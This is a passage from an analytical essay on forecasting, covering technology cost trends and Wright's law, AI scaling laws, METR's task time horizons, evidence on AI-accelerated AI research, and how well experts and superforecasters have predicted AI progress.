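| 10 | 37% | 12% to 115% | 33% |
| 20 | 14% | 2% to 87% | 50% |

The forecaster can be fairly confident that the cost will fall, since it has only about a 4% chance of being higher in ten years. The size of the fall is much less certain.

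To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the five latest yearly changes for each. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. One likely reason is that shocks aren't independent, so one unusually good year tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond adjusted the formula to allow for this, and the new version matched the errors well. In the ten-year example, the adjustment widens the range to 8–169% of today's cost and raises the chance of a higher cost to about 10%.

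The number 6,391 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because many of the hindcasts cover overlapping years of the same technology and 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals. Still, the growth of the errors looked much the same when the researchers removed half the technologies at random. They also found that fast-improving technologies are harder to forecast. For example, the yearly shocks to the cost of transistors were about twelve times as large as those to the cost of milk.

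The adjusted formula gave about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. This estimate depends on the assumption that progress will remain about as fast and as irregular as before, not on a prediction of how engineers will improve the panels. The hindcasts are evidence for that assumption.

### Trend models and expert judgement

Trend models mostly outperformed experts in a test on six energy technologies, even though experts know about work in progress that no price chart includes. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared actual costs in 2019 with forecasts that experts had made up to ten years earlier and forecasts that the models would have made from the data of the time. The models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The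 models' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre.

The models did not do well either. For five of the six technologies, both methods gave median forecasts that were too high. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by government policies and by social and market forces. If so, the misses shared a cause and are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. The researchers also warn against concluding that models beat experts in general.

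Other forecasts show how badly experts can miss. A collection of 1,100 expert forecasts pointed to a battery-pack price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, which the market reached in 2024. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind-power experts surveyed in 2020 expected 2050 costs to be half what a 2015 survey had predicted.

These misses fit Deutsch's view that forecasters lean towards pessimism because they have not thought of the solutions. But other forecasts were too optimistic. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, progress more than eleven years ahead tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied. A forecaster therefore can't correct for pessimism by always expecting faster progress.

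Experts may be more useful for rating a technology's characteristics than for forecasting its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each needs customizing. Researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The method gives forecasters a starting point for a technology that is too new to have a cost trend.

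Predicting which technologies will succeed appears to be harder. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges that the magazine *MIT Technology Review* was poor at predicting breakthrough technologies. It suggests people might do better by watching which technologies are becoming economically feasible, as electronic components did over decades of rapid improvement.

### Forecasting output

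Anyone who uses Wright's law to forecast a price for a given year must also forecast output, which cannot grow exponentially forever. If battery output kept growing by 60% a year, the law would take the price from $100 in 2024 to about 30 cents in 2050, far too little to pay for the materials. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* projects $27 for 2050. The price would reach that level after only four more doublings of total output, so the projection implies that growth will slow sharply.

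Forecasters often assume that output follows an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. The early part of the curve contains little information about where it will level off. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) forecast that solar panels will supply between 18 and 290 trillion kilowatt-hours a year by 2050, a 90% range whose upper end is sixteen times its lower end. Even so, they conclude that the most ambitious official scenarios are too pessimistic about solar power.

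Combining several models can make forecasts more accurate. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* compared 72 versions of a growth model and found that none was consistently best. A weighted combination forecast the years 2017 to 2022 more accurately than any single version. But solar panels, heat pumps and battery cars still tended to spread faster than the combination's median forecasts, and biogas more slowly.

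### When a trend breaks

The trend in AI chip sales has changed recently. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI fitted a single trend to the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter since 2022, and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You fitted two periods separately in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. They estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

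The later estimate falls outside the January range. This could happen because that range covered only the uncertainty in the average growth rate, assuming one trend held throughout, and was not a forecast of how fast sales would grow next. Someone who extended the 2023 rate for two more years would have expected quarterly sales to grow 36-fold, nearly six times as much as they did at the slower rate.

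Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to the release of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Nvidia's H100 chip. It found some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but this was not statistically significant, and sales may only have paused before the next generation of chips. The growth rate also depends on what is measured. In November Epoch estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

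Critics of extrapolation object that trends stop without warning. The cost of building coal-fired power stations, for example, fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. Trends can also speed up. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching cargo into orbit has closely followed Wright's law, but began to fall faster with each doubling around 2010. Its central forecast is that the cost will fall from about $3,800 per kilogram now to $300 in 2040, assuming the cargo launched keeps growing at its average rate since 2010.

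Farmer and Lafond reply that their error ranges already allow for some breaks in trend. Their data contain several clear breaks, which made the hindcasts miss by more. Because they adjusted the formula to match the errors that occurred, its ranges are wider than they would be if every trend had been steady. This is a good answer to someone who says only that a trend might break, but it is less convincing in some circumstances.

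A forecaster with little data has seen few breaks or none. Suppose the forecaster in the earlier example had only five yearly changes instead of twenty, and also had to estimate *K* from them. Even without the adjustment for related shocks, the ten-year range would run from about 4% to 360% of today's cost, which is too wide to be of much use. With new technologies, the form of the model is also uncertain. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) notes that forecasters must make assumptions about, for instance, whether manufacturers learn from production worldwide or only from production nearby.

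The reply also fails when something new drives the change, because past errors reflect only the kinds of disturbance that have already happened. Farmer and Lafond's data end before AI systems did much engineering, so their error ranges can't show how much such systems might speed up progress. Pooling many technologies doesn't help if the new cause affects all of them at once, as energy policy apparently did before 2019.

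Finally, researchers tend to study trends that lasted. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including nuclear power. They chose these using each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data, which excludes any product that failed sooner. The error ranges are therefore most reliable for a technology that is already known to be improving. A forecast of whether a new type of reactor will become cheaper should include nuclear power among the past cases.

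## How far measurements foretell what an AI system will be able to do

Before building a new language model, AI developers can very accurately forecast its training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Most people outside the laboratories instead want to know whether a future system will write reliable software or do useful research. To answer that, a forecaster has to estimate how the loss affects test scores and how test scores relate to real work, and the forecast becomes less reliable at each step.

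### From computing power to loss

A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, the loss is the average of −ln *p*. Researchers have known since the 1990s that errors of this kind tend to fall as a power of the amount of training data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the formula that developers now use most, which they call a scaling law:

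*L* = *E* + *a*/*N*^(*α*) + *b*/*D*^(*β*).

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's limited size and by the limited training data.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated *E* as 1.69, *a* as 406.4, *b* as 410.7, *α* as 0.34 and *β* as 0.28. With these values, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data should have a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data would reduce the loss to about 1.81, and training would take roughly 100 times as much computation.

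OpenAI used a similar curve to forecast the loss of GPT-4, the model it released in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes how researchers fitted the curve to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and made the forecast shortly after the main run began. The forecast was very accurate, even though it extended the trend far beyond the data. But OpenAI trained the small models by the same method as the large one, so the forecast did not have to allow for any new idea. In Popper's terms, a scaling law is a trend, and one of its conditions is that the method stays the same.

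### From loss to abilities

When loss falls from 1.94 to 1.81, the model typically gives the right token a 16% chance instead of 14%, but we can't tell from this whether it has learned to multiply.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success on a set of short programming problems from training runs that used at most a thousandth of the computing power. Performance was harder to forecast on a test called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. GPT-4 reversed a trend of larger models doing worse on this test than smaller ones, so extending the earlier scores would have produced a forecast in the wrong direction.

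Other abilities seemed to appear without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, scored close to zero if they had fewer than 13 billion parameters, and the score jumped at 13 billion.

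Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. The arithmetic test gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a task has *k* steps, and the model gets each one right with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole task right is *p*^(*k*). For a task with 20 steps, this gives:

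| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

A model's accuracy on each step could rise steadily from 0.80 to 0.95 while its score on whole tasks stayed near zero and then rose suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the sudden jump in scores became a gradual improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

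Measuring a model's accuracy on each step helps a forecaster, but people usually care about the whole task, where small errors in the forecast accuracy per step become large ones. If a forecaster expects an accuracy of 0.95 per step and the model achieves 0.92, it will complete 19% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%. The forecaster also has to know what the steps are. They are easy to list for long multiplication, but for a theorem that nobody has proved, finding them is most of the discovery, and there is no partial score to extrapolate.

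Later tests also show that better scoring solves only part of the problem. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined existing data on how task performance changes with loss. After a suitable transformation, a straight line, which would be easy to extend, fit the data closely only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. A review, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), lists tasks on which performance jumps, gets worse in larger models, or falls and then recovers. It concludes that choosing metrics carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't remove it.

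The same review describes a more encouraging result from 2025. Models with the same loss had similar abilities, even when they differed in size, design and training settings, as long as they had learned from the same data. That condition matters a great deal because developers keep changing the data. They also train models further after the stage that the scaling law describes, for example by rewarding them for solving math problems correctly.

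*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* proposes replacing the fixed formula with a neural network that forecasts the scores from more detailed information about each training run. Such a network could learn irregular patterns that have occurred before, but it would have no examples of what a new training method does.

### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, extrapolates a trend in the tasks that AI systems can complete, without using the loss. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

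METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, and where it has no reliable times it uses estimates. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that it can use over many steps, then tries each task six times, and a computer marks the results. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, METR fits the curve

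ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

When *p* is 0.5, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). When *p* is 0.8, the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/*β*). If *β* is 0.6, a system with a 50% horizon of five hours has an 80% horizon of about one hour.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time an agent spends on them, and agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

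These are some of the published estimates. They come from more than one version of the test suite, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

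### How the extrapolations have fared

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months after o3, it would have reached about five hours by February 2026, less than half the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis with later data, puts the doubling time at about 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1 months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about nine hours by the same date.

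The difference between the two rates matters more over longer periods. Kwa and colleagues estimated that, if their results carried over to real software work, AI systems would be able to automate many month-long tasks by early 2030. Starting from Opus 4.6, the horizon would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the spring of 2028 at the slower rate and in the middle of 2027 at the faster one.

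Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, tried to allow for the faster pace. In January 2026 Cotra gave a middle estimate of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Seven weeks after the forecast, following the Opus 4.6 result, even the adjusted estimate looked much too low. So for about a year the people who extended this trend got the direction right but underestimated the speed, as many forecasters of solar panels and batteries did.

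The measurements have become less precise. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the model completed most of the tasks, and few were hard enough to show its limit. METR (2026) had added longer tasks in January, but it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced much longer tasks in November, along with some that are not marked automatically.

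Measurements this noisy don't determine the shape of the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that several growth curves fit the past about equally well and differ mainly in what they imply for the future. The error formula for technology costs assumes one steady average rate, so it would give ranges that are too narrow here.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated how difficult each task was for the systems. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute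 that time horizons have grown exponentially, but this does not imply that ability has grown steadily. Nobody yet knows how difficulty grows among tasks that take weeks.

Many uses also need a much higher success rate than 50%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, as measured in human time. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

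2^(−*t*/*h*),

which is the 20-step calculation with minutes in place of steps. A system with *h* equal to 12 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes. To raise the 99% horizon to 12 hours would take about six doublings, or 26 months at the recent rate. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend, but it does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks.

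### From tests to real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by a computer. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

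The Remote Labor Index resembles a job more closely. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

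A forecaster in October 2025 had a well-defined quantity to predict but almost no past data to extrapolate from. The index also has the scoring problem that Schaeffer and colleagues described, because it scores each project only on whether it meets the professional's standard. If a typical project had 20 steps that all had to be right, accuracy per step would have to rise from 0.83 to 0.96 for the score to rise from 2.5% to 41.3%. Real projects are less tidy, but the calculation shows how steadily improving agents could go from almost useless to often useful in 13 months. It also suggests caution about very low scores, since a score of 2.5% can make success look further away than it is.

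Scores on one test can also be a poor guide to performance on another. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch gave six models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, a gap that a forecast based only on the index would have missed.

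None of the six models fully met the standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch's staff found that the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at a first attempt and miss the most important findings. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. The tasks are few and come from a single organisation, so the 17 points may not hold elsewhere. But the results do show that two models with the same benchmark score can differ enough to matter to an employer.

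METR found a similar weakness in its November tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that call for judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made the fastest gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reward the model for getting it right. They cannot easily reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. The trends are therefore best established for work that is easy to check, and they provide the least evidence about the judgement on which much research depends.

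Ramez Naam, a writer, thinks the gap is large enough to discredit the best-known forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares those forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published on how often agents succeed at the companies' own employees' tasks. An estimate that converts benchmark scores into METR's units gives the best systems of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam uses the same models in both the estimate and the company data, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

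Part of the remaining gap may come from the employees' requests. If more than a fifth of them are impossible as stated, no system can reach 80% success at any task length. Naam discusses this objection, which weakens the comparison at 80% more than it would at 50%. But unclear and impossible requests are part of ordinary work. Naam's figures don't undermine METR's trend on its own tasks, but they are strong evidence that a one-day horizon does not mean a system can replace an employee for a day.

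### AI that helps to build its successors

All these extrapolations assume that the process behind the trend stays roughly the same. That assumption is weakest if AI systems take over the research that improves AI (sometimes called recursive self-improvement). *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Some observers took the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation and a rapid acceleration were coming. Others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Chip designers, for example, used computers to design better computers for much of the history of Moore's law, and progress stayed close to the trend.

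The companies have since published measurements. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labour. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

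In November OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimated that agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at about 75% of those that involved code for running finished models.

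Google DeepMind's safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

Both companies can be right. OpenAI counted tasks, whereas Google looked at overall progress. If agents take over a share *s* of the work and do it *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

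1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

With *s* at one half and *k* at 10, the factor is 1.8, and it cannot exceed 2 however fast the agents become. OpenAI likewise warns that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck. It adds that experiments also need computing power, of which it had much more in 2026. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the extra computing power may partly explain the record.

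Google's position has also become less clear. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports a late November interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. An executive's remark is weaker evidence than an index, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. But AI could be contributing even if the index is steady, because its growing help could be offsetting the increasing difficulty of the problems.

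The strongest evidence of a speed-up concerns Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's score on its own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up in the coming year.

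These numbers are uncertain. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The scores come mostly from well-specified tasks, where measured progress is fastest. Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

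For a forecaster, a single speed-up matters less than whether it feeds on itself. If AI doubled the pace of research once and no more, time horizons that double every 4.3 months would start to double every 2.15 months, and in a year they would grow 48-fold instead of 7-fold. That would be a large error, but the forecaster could correct it after a few measurements. Feedback would change the pace again and again. The next table shows how long a number of doublings would take if the first took 4.3 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more because research was getting harder:

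| Doublings | Total growth | Each 10% shorter | All equal | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 18 months | 22 months | 26 months |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 28 months | 43 months | 69 months |
| 20 | about 1,000,000-fold | 38 months | 86 months | 246 months |

If the doublings kept getting shorter at this rate, infinitely many would fit into 43 months. That is impossible, so something would have to slow the process first, but the formula can't be used to predict when. If Google's finding holds for the whole industry, a forecaster can keep using the middle column with the usual errors. If METR's estimate is right and the acceleration continues, the column with shorter doublings is the better guide for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's result puts full recursive self-improvement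 less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the speed-up will keep growing, and METR's evidence for that growth is about one year of data from one company.

Like forecasts from Moore's law, these calculations leave out the inventions, and they fail if new training methods are much better or worse than earlier ones. After five doublings the three cases are only a few months apart, a difference that is hard to detect when the estimate of a single doubling time ranges from 3.7 to 5.1 months. To tell the cases apart sooner, evaluators would need tests that stay accurate as the systems improve, but METR's main suite became unreliable at 16 hours.

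## How well people and machines forecast AI and world events

For decades, most forecasts of AI came from people's judgement, and hardly anyone checked them. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when a machine would match human abilities, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year so they could compare experts with journalists and other amateurs.

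Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 amateur predictions. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without AI arriving followed much the same pattern. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. The predictions did not fit the popular theory that experts expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

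Armstrong and Sotala expected date forecasts like these to be poor, partly because someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive may never learn whether they were right. They also distinguished grind, which is familiar work, from insight, which requires new ideas. A manager can estimate roughly when a team will finish a video game because the work is familiar, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a famous problem. Anyone who uses the growth of computing power to predict when AI will arrive is treating it as grind, and has to show that it needs no new ideas.

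### Surveys of AI researchers

People who publish predictions may be unusually confident, so surveys of a whole field should give a fairer picture. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander looks back at Katja Grace's 2016 survey, which 352 AI researchers answered. Their median estimate for when AI would write high-school essays was 2026, but ChatGPT could do it in 2022.

Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and again in 2023, when they asked about four times as many people. The middle date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the middle answer was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two 2023 answers should have been close, but the change in wording moved the date by 69 years. This suggests that most respondents had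 no settled view.

More than 1,000 researchers answered the next survey, in December 2024. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems.

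### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a more careful test in 2022. As *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part for four months. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier contests, mostly on world politics. The participants discussed their forecasts in four stages, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

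By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result on each of four tests of AI. The forecasters predicted scores on three benchmarks and a date for the Olympiad question.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
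| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, the superforecasters especially. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised every score, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four. If the least likely outcome could occur only when the other three did, the chance of all four would be 2.3% by the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% by the experts'.

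In 2022 nobody knew how to build a system that could win Olympiad gold, so this question is close to the kind of test that could count against Deutsch. The forecasters did badly on it. Someone who ignored the possibility because of the 2.3% forecast would have been unprepared three years later.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. For the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Their forecasts, like those of energy costs, were sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic.

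Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: predict no change, or predict that the current trend will continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules had some advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

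### The expert panel

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys a few hundred experts, along with superforecasters and the public. The experts disagree widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the top quarter gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The bottom quarter gave a 30% chance. If mathematicians confirm the solution that AI seems to have found in September 2026, the Brier scores for those two forecasts will be 0.04 and 0.49.

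For one of the panel's best-known results, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The average expert answered 23%. Early summaries misreported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, and a comment on *Introducing LEAP* describes how the institute corrected the wording after criticism. The same answer can come from very different forecasts. One expert might see a 23% chance that everyone on the panel will call progress rapid, while another might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

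Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, checked its early forecasts of quantities. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel predicted. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

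Todd gives two reasons for predicting too little progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought too much in terms of percentage points when forecasting test scores. On a hard test, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecast of two more points next time will be far too low.

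Todd's timing favours this conclusion, because he wrote in October 2026, when a forecast for December could already have proved too low but not yet too high. But the FrontierMath miss is too large for timing to explain. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now.

Company leaders made the opposite mistake. Todd estimates that what they said would happen within six months typically took between six and eighteen.

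### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains many dated claims, and two of the people who wrote it have marked their own work. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared its quantity forecasts with events and found that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this to about 75%. Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90%. Here are some of the individual forecasts:

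| Forecast | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading AI company's yearly revenue rate in September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

The scenario was too fast on the software test and the valuation, and too slow on revenue. At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event it places in April 2027, two years after its publication, would come in May 2028. At 75%, it would come in December 2027. Either error is much smaller than most of the panel's on FrontierMath, but the forecasters graded themselves and could choose which measures to combine and how. Their preferred method gave 65%, while averaging over individual predictions instead of categories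 gives 75%.

The scenario's grade on METR's 80% time horizon depends on which curve counts as the forecast. The horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published graph, which contained an error.

Naam rates the scenario far lower, based on OpenAI's and Google's internal data. The scenario's 80% horizon was 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's, though impossible or unclear requests probably explain part of the gap. The scenario has done fairly well on benchmarks and money, but apparently much worse on how long agents can work unaided in a real company. Its most important claim, that AI will take over AI research during 2027, cannot be judged yet.

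### Forecasts over 25 years

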